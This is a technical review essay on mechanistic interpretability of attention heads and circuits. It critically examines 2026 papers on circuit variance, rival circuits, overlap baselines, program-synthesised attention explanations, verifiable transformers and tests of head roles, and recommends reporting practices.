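Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much both the circuit and its error vary under the bootstrap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses CEAP, a modified version of edge attribution with integrated gradients, to try to reduce this variation. It reports that CEAP makes circuits substantially more stable under resampling, with a theoretical guarantee. A simpler remedy is to repeat the selection and keep only the edges selected in most runs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised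 accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

More data can't remove variation that comes from the model itself. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, rewording changes the circuit because prompts with different templates tend to activate different parts of the model. The paper concludes that no single circuit can explain a task that people can phrase in countless ways, and finds that making circuits sparser doesn't help. Méloux and colleagues found less variation when they reworded the IOI prompts, with GPT-2's circuits sharing about 94% of their edges. However, those prompts were paraphrases of one kind of sentence, so circuits could still change more when the wording is less similar.

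### Searching for rival circuits

A selection can be unstable because the search is noisy or because several circuits in the same model can each do the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, published in May 2026, looks for such alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Its method learns an edge mask under zero ablation, then repeats the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits.

On IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges, for an index of 0.019. The search penalised overlap, yet the two circuits shared about twice as many edges as expected by chance, though the paper describes the overlap as close to chance. Still, more than nine-tenths of each circuit's edges were absent from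 the other. Eight other task sets gave similar pairs, with accuracies above 91% and indices between 0.051 and 0.110.

The paper also repeated the IOI search 20 times from different starting points, without the penalty. The resulting circuits overlapped a good deal more than random ones would. Together they contained 6,560 distinct edges, of which 20 appeared in every circuit. Twenty random circuits of the same size would contain about 15,000 distinct edges, and almost certainly no edge common to all 20. The ratio of 20 to 6,560, or 0.3%, understates the agreement because the number of edges common to all the circuits cannot rise as more circuits are added.

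With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, and these 11 alone reached over 90% accuracy. An exhaustive search then reduced them to three edges with 86.7% accuracy:

input → first MLP block → value input of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. This suggests how such a small circuit could work. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit can do the task alone but doesn't show how the model normally does it.

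The paper argues that even these three edges aren't essential. With all three banned, its search found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy, but found accurate ones after the task was split by the order of the names. In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

That second result is odd because the three edges form a chain, and removing any one of them breaks it. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is gone, the head's value input can affect the answer only through the last two MLP blocks and the heads in layer 11. It is hard to see why also removing that input would lower accuracy by 68 points, so the result needs an independent check.

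The number of alternative circuits also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. The paper ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two training objectives. The least similar pair of circuits had a similarity index of 0.064 when training rewarded only the right answer, and 0.340 when it rewarded matching the full model's output probabilities. Accuracy is a loose standard because a circuit passes if the right name gets a higher logit than the wrong one by any margin.

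The paper's theoretical argument relies on the same looseness. It assumes that each edge contributes roughly independently to the final logits. GPT-2 small has more than 10^1,900 possible sets of 1,000 edges, so some very different sets must have nearly the same total effect. If the right answer leads by enough, the small difference in effect doesn't change the prediction. This proves that rival circuits exist under these assumptions, but not that the model uses each of them.

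### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026, shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome* but interprets such differences in another way, arguing that two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. Greedy methods have to choose among redundant routes, and a small change in the prompts can lead them to choose a different one.

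The experiment used a copying task in which each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with words from four frequency bands and a fifth, mixed condition. They used three datasets for each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. Only 21–27% of the edges selected for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. Word frequency therefore explained only a little of the variation, most of which came from repeating the selection.

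These differences had little effect on performance. Across the five models, circuits tested on another dataset from the same band kept 99–102% of their accuracy. On other bands, average accuracy fell by 2–3 percentage points, for example from 88% to 86% in Pythia-1.4B. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

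The average hides one large gap, in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits selected on rarer words reached 92.1% on common words, while circuits selected on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger and the gap was reversed in four of the five models, which supports that explanation.

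The paper's most direct test of specialisation is less convincing. It starts with the core of edges selected in all five conditions and adds the edges specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others. But the full circuits also outperform the core by 76 points, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore probably added every edge outside the core, including many that several bands share. The small drop in accuracy between bands is better evidence about specialisation.

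The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted value at least 94% of the time. The model may already have found the answer by that point, so this shows that it represents the answer similarly across bands, but not necessarily that it computes the answer similarly. As a check, the researchers applied their tests to six small transformers trained to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

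The two papers agree that a single search finds one of many circuits that work. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats accurate circuits that share few edges as separate mechanisms, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* rejects that inference. Both could be right about their own circuits, because they studied different tasks and used different kinds of search. Repeating an ordinary search may find variants of one mechanism, while a search that penalises overlap between circuits and zeroes the rest of the model may find shortcuts that the intact model doesn't use.

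Researchers can tell these cases apart with prompts on which the proposed mechanisms give different answers. In IOI, for example, they could use sentences in which both names occur twice. If the three-edge circuit only counts names, it should no longer rank the correct name above the other. If the full model still does, the circuit isn't a good explanation of how the model works.

### How ties can create overlap

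Selected heads can also overlap because of the rule used to rank them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 8 layers of 128 heads to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. On prompts that both models solved, the lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight shared heads.

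Many heads had equal numbers of connections, however, and the program broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order. If every head had one connection, this rule would select the first ten heads in both models and the index would be 1. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common. On prompts that the models narrowly failed, the index fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

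They then scored the heads by a gradient method that produced no ties at the cutoff. The average index was 0.00585, against a reported chance level of 0.00534. The chance level is easy to check. The probability that two random sets of ten from 1,024 heads share exactly s heads is

P(s) = C(10, s) · C(1014, 10 − s) / C(1024, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two lists that share s heads have an index of s/(20 − s).

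| Heads in common | Probability | Jaccard index | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9061 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0902 | 0.0526 | 0.00475 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | 0.1111 | 0.00040 |
| 3 or more | 0.0001 | 0.18 or more | 0.00001 |

The products add up to 0.00516, slightly below the reported figure. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion and could arise if Sheng and Fu estimated the chance level from random draws. For two sets of ten heads from GPT-2 small's 144, the same calculation gives 0.038, so the overlap in a small model must be much higher to exceed chance.

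The observed 0.00585 is also less precise than it looks, because it apparently reflects a single head that the two models shared on one of the nine tasks. One such match gives an average of (1/19)/9 = 0.00585, while chance predicts 0.9 shared heads across the nine pairs of lists. The scores still carried some information, since ablating the top-ranked weights did more damage than ablating random ones in 16 of 18 cases.

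The two models are separate networks and may use heads with different numbers for the same job, so this result doesn't show that their mechanisms differ. Comparing heads by number makes more sense for two circuits in the same model.

A high index can be just as misleading. Sheng and Fu also grouped connections by layer and type and compared the top ten groups from repeated extractions on the same model. The index was 0.78–0.80, but random sets in the sparse model scored nearly as high, at 0.75–0.77. Random sets would score this high if they were drawn from a pool of only about a dozen groups.

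### What to report

Anyone who publishes a selected set of heads should give enough detail for others to run these checks.

| Choice | What to state |
|---|---|
| Ablation | The replacement values, whether they apply to heads or edges, the token positions, and the score under at least one other ablation |
| Data | The number of prompts and resamples, the average Jaccard index between resamples, and how often each head made the selection |
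| Ties | The number of heads with equal scores at the cutoff, the rule for choosing among them, and the overlap when the choice is random |
| Overlap baseline | The pool and size of the random sets, and their average Jaccard index |

Sheng and Fu also ask for the extraction rule, its threshold, and whether queries and keys count as separate nodes. For someone deciding which heads to study, the most useful of these figures is how often each head was selected. A head that appears in 95 of 100 resamples is a safer place to start than one that appears in 40, even if both are in the final circuit.

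## Explaining what the selected heads do

A list of heads that matter for a behaviour identifies which heads to study, but not what any of them does. An ablation score measures only how much worse the model gets without a head. The label "name mover" is an explanation because we can check whether the head attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

Researchers have automated the search for circuits much further than the explanation of their components. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language-model agents could explain what each component does. They gave the agents 84 small transformers with known circuits, containing 163 components in all. For each component, an agent looked at attention patterns and activations, proposed a role, and tested its proposal by intervening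 on the component. The best agent chose the correct label from five possible roles 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Its written descriptions were weaker, and no agent's descriptions averaged above 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger agents usually proposed roles that fitted what they had seen, and more of their failures came afterwards, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run and hypotheses they never settled.

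### Share of heads and share of behaviour

Explaining a quarter of a model's heads does not mean explaining a quarter of its behaviour. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies one head in GPT-2 small, the negative name mover 10.7. The head attends to earlier tokens that the model is about to predict and lowers their logits. Keeping only this behaviour preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, so the paper explains most of what the head does, but it covers only 0.7% of the model's heads.

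One way to measure the share of behaviour is to replace a set of heads S with their explanations and compare the result with deleting the same heads. With L for the model's loss, the explained share is

(L(S deleted) − L(S replaced)) / (L(all heads deleted) − L(intact))

Suppose a model has four heads whose effects on the loss simply add up:

| Head | Loss added by deleting it | Loss added by replacing it with an explanation |
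|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Deleting A and B adds 0.03 to the loss and replacing them adds 0.02, so the explanations of these two heads, half of the model, preserve only 0.01 of the 0.63 at stake, or 2%. Replacing C and D adds 0.44, but deleting them adds 0.60, so their explanations preserve 0.16, or 25%. An experiment that starts with the heads that are easiest to replace can therefore report a large share of heads replaced and a small added loss while explaining almost none of the behaviour.

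### Programs that imitate attention patterns

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind. For each head, they wanted a short Python program that takes a sentence and predicts where the head attends. They recorded the head's attention on simple children's stories, gave a language model a summary of the strongest weights, and asked it to write a program that would reproduce them. The language model could revise each program once, after seeing the program's best and worst results. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3B, and cost about $150.

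They scored each program by how much its predicted attention weights Â overlap with the real weights A:

IoU = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a head puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens and the program puts everything on the first, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. Because each row of weights sums to one, a score of 0.7 means that about 82% of the head's attention overlaps with the program's.

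Each head was then matched with the best-scoring program in the library, which was rarely the one written for it. In TinyLlama, a program written for another head fitted better in 99.9% of cases. Average scores were 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B in the main text, but 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama in an appendix. BERT, which attends in both directions, had the lowest scores.

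The programs replace only the attention weights and keep the model's own value and output matrices, so they don't explain what a head does with the tokens it attends to. In IOI, for example, one program could fit both the name movers and the negative name movers, even though these heads have opposite effects on the answer.

### Replacing the best-fitting heads first

Hayes and colleagues replaced the models' real attention with programs, starting with the heads whose programs had the highest overlap. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. They measured perplexity on the same kind of stories they had used to write the programs.

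They compared this with two controls that changed the same heads in the same order. In the first, each head got a random program from a different category, for example one that follows syntax in place of one that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. This shows that the model is sensitive to where these heads attend, but the control is easy to beat, because a wrong program feeds misleading information to every later layer.

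Zero ablation is the more useful control, because a program that does no better than deleting the head it replaces preserves nothing of value. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs did better than deletion at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads (some 176) had been replaced or deleted. Over that range, the small rise in perplexity is not evidence that the programs explain anything the model uses.

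The results on six question-answering benchmarks have the same problem. Hayes and colleagues report that replacing 30–40% of heads with programs didn't significantly lower accuracy, and conclude that their method captures nearly all of what those heads do. But deleting the heads gives almost the same accuracy as replacing them until about half are gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The tests could also miss small losses, because with 200 questions per benchmark, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

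The averaged attention weights that Hassid and colleagues used would make a good intermediate control between deleting a head and replacing it with a program. If these fixed weights did as well as the programs, there would be little reason to think the programs explain how a head responds to a sentence.

### Are the easiest heads the least important?

Hayes and colleagues think most of the heads they replaced first in TinyLlama are attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even a head with little to contribute has to attend somewhere, and in many heads most of the weight goes to the first token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that if the value vector at that token is zero, a head that attends only there outputs zero. A program that always picks the first token would get a perfect overlap score for such a head, even though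 the head's output is zero.

Some evidence suggests that heads that attend heavily to the first token are expendable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether they can be removed safely, and *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) summarises its finding as a negligible loss of accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in three families of models. However, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similarly strong sinks can have opposite effects on performance. The attention pattern alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a head matters.

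Adler, Byers and Crovella found a similar pattern with a different kind of explanation in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). They predicted each head's output from its average behaviour towards the tokens in the context, ignoring their order. Replacing every head in GPT-2 small with this prediction raised the loss by 2.4 on ordinary text, but by 9.2 on prompts that require induction and 9.9 on prompts that teach a task by example. The 20 heads that this method predicted worst included several induction heads and all three name movers from the IOI circuit. A random draw of 20 heads would include all three name movers about once in 400 draws.

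These heads are hard to explain with an average that ignores order, but the one-line rule "attend to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token" describes an induction head quite well. Which heads are easy to explain depends on the form of the explanation and on what one is trying to explain. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules for the content of each head's output in GPT-2 small, such as "a Canadian city, then later the word 'speaks', promotes 'English'". Their rules fitted the early layers best, and later layers needed more rules. Hayes and colleagues, who predicted only where heads attend, found the early layers of the same model harder.

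### Replacing the most important heads first

To find out whether the programs cover the heads that matter, one could rank the heads by importance and replace them from the top:

1. Rank all heads by how much the loss rises when each is ablated.
2. Replace the top k with their best programs and measure the loss on new text.
3. Delete the same k heads and measure again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random sets of k heads.

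The gap between steps 2 and 3 measures how much of the important heads' work the programs preserve. If it is close to zero while the programs still do well in Hayes and colleagues' order, their method has mostly explained heads that the model does not need. A large gap would be much better evidence than the 16% figure that the programs explain the heads, even if the total rise in perplexity were higher. The ranking would still miss backup heads and have the other usual faults of single-head scores.

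Hayes and colleagues didn't run this test, and there seems to be no published version of it. *HydraHead* (2026) comes closest but does the reverse. It uses activation patching to find the most important heads, keeps their attention unchanged, and approximates the rest with a calculation that takes less compute, to make the model faster.

Converting the whole model into a program would make the order irrelevant. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) tries to do this with RASP, a programming language designed to describe transformers. The method failed to convert some models, even when the program only had to match them on inputs of the lengths they were trained on.

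### Retraining around an installed program

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, first posted in May and revised in July, Somani (2026) tried to prove claims about circuits with a solver, which is software that either proves a precise statement or returns a counterexample. Ordinary attention multiplies many variables together, which makes such proofs intractable at the size of GPT-2, so Somani replaced selected heads' attention with simple programs that choose positions by token and location. Somani then ran into the problem that replacing a head usually makes a model somewhat worse, and although retraining can repair the damage, the repaired model may no longer use the program.

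The first experiments used a model with about 8,000 parameters that had to pick the closing quotation mark or bracket to match an opening one. Ordinary retraining restored the model's performance, but removing the program afterwards made no difference, because other components were now doing the same computation. When Somani changed the training to make the replaced heads individually necessary, the computation moved to a later head. The program became necessary only after he replaced that head too and penalised the model for succeeding when the programs were removed, both one at a time and all together.

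This approach failed in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Somani replaced two heads, 7.11 and 9.0, with programs and tested the model on 1,280 prompts that required a choice between a single and a double quotation mark. After retraining, the model still chose correctly with both programs removed. He then ablated the same two heads in the model as it was before he installed any programs, and it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. The model already had a backup route, and retraining only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts.

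Freezing every parameter outside the program heads prevented any new bypass. Somani trained only the matrices that determine what those heads read and write. Removing the heads therefore removes everything that training changed, so the rest of the model must give the same answers as it did before training. Freezing left the original backup route in place. The model now got all 1,280 prompts right with the programs and still got 1,256 right without them.

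Head 9.0 was unnecessary, which left a circuit of three edges from the input through the first MLP block and head 7.11 to the output. The solver confirmed that this circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts and that each edge is necessary for some of them. Somani states that the proof concerns a model he altered, on a fixed list of prompts that he also used to build the circuit. The proof doesn't show that the original head 7.11 worked like the program. For brackets, which require the same procedure with different symbols, the only circuit that made no errors on new prompts contained all 144 heads.

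Hayes and colleagues didn't retrain their models, so no new bypass could form, but existing backup routes may still have compensated for mistakes in their programs. As with the rival circuits that can each do a task alone, a correct answer doesn't show which route the model took.

### A stress test of head roles

Programs describe heads explicitly, but most published descriptions of a head's role are looser, such as "this head selects the arithmetic operation". In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested what the usual evidence for such claims shows. He used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7–8 billion parameters and six families of prompts: arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates, times, and facts as a control.

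To select heads, he followed the ablation method of *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). He zeroed each head and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, Δ. A head's selectivity for a family is

s = Δ(this family) − the largest Δ for any other family

He ranked the heads by s and selected the top five for each of the 18 combinations of model and family. Removing the five heads for times in Qwen, for example, reduced performance by 1.875 on times and by at most 0.486 on any other family, a selectivity of 1.389.

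Quirke counts 13 of the 18 cases as cleanly selective, two as selective with wider damage and three as not selective. Two of the 13 belong to the factual control, so 11 of the 15 computation cases were cleanly selective. The boundary between clean selectivity and wider damage is hard to follow. He counts Llama's heads for dates as clean, although removing them did 60% as much damage to another family as to dates, but he counts Mistral's heads for digits as causing wider damage when the equivalent figure was 44%.

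He then put the selected heads through further tests:

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Can a simple classifier tell the prompt family from the heads' outputs? | Yes, with 76–93% accuracy |
| Repair | Does restoring a head's normal output on the same prompt undo the damage? | Yes, for many heads |
| Transfer | Does a head's output from one prompt bring its operation to another? | No clean case |

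The reading test gave little evidence about the selected heads in particular. Random heads from the same layers were at least as easy to read as the selected heads, so the information is probably available in much of the model.

Head 0.0 in Qwen shows how a role claim can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Removing the head damages answers about times, and restoring its output over the prompt repairs 82% of that damage. If the head carried the requested operation, moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should push the model towards the answer for addition. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head seems to carry general context from the prompt.

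Head 23.12 in Qwen looked specific to arithmetic, but removing it turned 9.2% of arithmetic answers from right to wrong and did the same to 10% of answers in another family. The head appears to support whichever answer the model is about to give.

Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 computation cases, and his checks don't establish whether the test would have detected a real effect. The same kind of intervention, applied to the residual stream, raised success in Qwen from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify a task, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, the intervention could override the instruction in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive.

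Transfer is also the wrong test for some roles. A name mover's output contains a particular name, so moving that output to another prompt should transfer the name, not a general ability to find indirect objects. Failing the test is evidence that a head does not carry a reusable instruction, but it is not evidence against every claim about what the head does.
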